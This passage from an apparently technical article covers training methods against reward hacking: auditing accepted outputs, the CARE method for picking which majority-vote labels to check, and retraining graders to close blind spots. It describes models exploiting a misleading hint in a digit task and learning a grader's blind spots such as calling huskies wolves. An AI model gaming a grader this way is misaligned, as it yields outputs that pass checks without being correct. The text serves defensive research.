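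The experiments used only partly idealised conditions. In the simulated task with a neural network, the projected correction made accepted errors rarer and correct outputs more common. Subtracting h without the projection at first reduced both accepted errors and correct outputs. In the digit-replacement task, ordinary training left only 2.2% of the language model's test answers correct. With the projected correction, 97.2% were correct when every accepted output was audited and 95.2% when a quarter were.

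The digit task suits sparse auditing unusually well. The main exploit is to copy a misleading hint from the prompt, so what the model learns from each audited copy applies to every other prompt. Random audits would catch an exploit that works only on huskies less often, because a varied dataset might contain few huskies. A program can also audit the digit task for free, which is rarely true of photographs or written critiques.

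### Choosing which labels to check

Developers can spend a limited auditing budget where a trusted label changes training the most, instead of auditing at random. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, study this for models that learn from majority votes over their own answers. During training, their method, CARE, selects which of these majority-vote labels a person should check.

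The method ranks questions by how much the true label would change the update. GRPO turns the rewards for a set of attempts into a list of scores, which determine how strongly to reinforce or discourage each attempt. The *corrective advantage gap* is the distance between the list based on the majority answer and the list based on the true answer.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question and five give the same answer. If that answer is right, the gap is zero and checking it would be wasted effort. If it is wrong and the other three attempts are all right, the two lists are opposites and the gap is 5.7, the largest possible. If all eight attempts are wrong, the gap is 2.8, but the true label gives every attempt the same reward, so the model learns nothing from it. The best questions to check are therefore those where the most common answer is wrong but some attempts are right.

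No one can calculate the gap without the true label, so CARE predicts it with two small classifiers. One estimates whether the majority answer is right, using the model's internal activity, the lengths of the attempts and how the answers are distributed. CARE trains on the most reliable majority answers without checking them, weighting each by how reliable it seems. For the remaining questions, the other classifier predicts how many attempts outside the majority are right. CARE sends the questions with the largest expected gaps for checking and drops the rest. The newly checked labels then help train both classifiers.

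The researchers trained on DAPO, where a 20% budget allows about 3,400 checks in each of two passes. The table gives average scores on six maths tests for models of three sizes.

| Labels used in training | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Majority votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% checked at random, votes for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
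| 20% checked by true gap, votes for the rest | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE, 20% checked | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All checked | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Checking a random fifth of the labels made almost no difference when training also used the votes on the other questions. CARE did better than choosing by the true gap, which is possible only because it also discards doubtful votes. In a separate test, models trained on the checked fifth alone outperformed those that also used all the unchecked votes, so much of the benefit comes from leaving out bad labels. CARE closed 55% to 88% of the distance between majority votes and full checking. For the smallest model, a 40% budget was enough to match full checking.

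A corrector can safely drop doubtful items from training because it can still correct them afterwards. Unanimous mistakes are harder to handle. If all eight attempts label a husky as a wolf, the answers look reliable, and CARE would probably not have them checked. Training on that photograph would not spread the error, since eight equal rewards produce no update, but nothing would correct it. Some random audits are still needed to find such errors.

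### Retraining the grader

Trusted labels can also improve the grader. Developers train the corrector for a while, have people label some of its outputs, retrain the grader on those labels and repeat. This helps because the new labels cover the kinds of outputs the corrector now produces. In the earlier example of a grader that is right 99% of the time, only 10 of every 1,000 training examples would come from the blind spot. Once half of the corrector's outputs exploit the blind spot, 1,000 new labels would include about 500 examples of it, and the grader would almost certainly learn from them. In Tang and colleagues' bound, retraining on the current outputs brings the coverage coefficient back to 1.

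*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) measured overoptimisation over several rounds of training a chatbot, using a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, as in OpenAI's experiments. The gap between the reward and the gold score shrank as the reward models improved, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and the problem never disappeared. The most robust approach was to restart the agent from its original weights each round instead of continuing from the previous round. Restarting removes habits the agent learned from the old grader, but it also limits how far the agent can improve.

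Labels were free in that study because a simulated judge provided them, but in practice every round needs a new batch. Three rounds with 1,000 outputs each would require 3,000 trusted labels, in addition to those that trained the first grader. These labels have to come from outside the system. If the old grader labels the corrector's outputs, the new grader learns the old one's mistakes, such as classifying huskies as wolves, from hundreds more examples. Developers also need to keep some trusted labels out of retraining, because each retrained grader has blind spots that the previous labels did not expose, and the held-out labels can show whether the corrector has found one.
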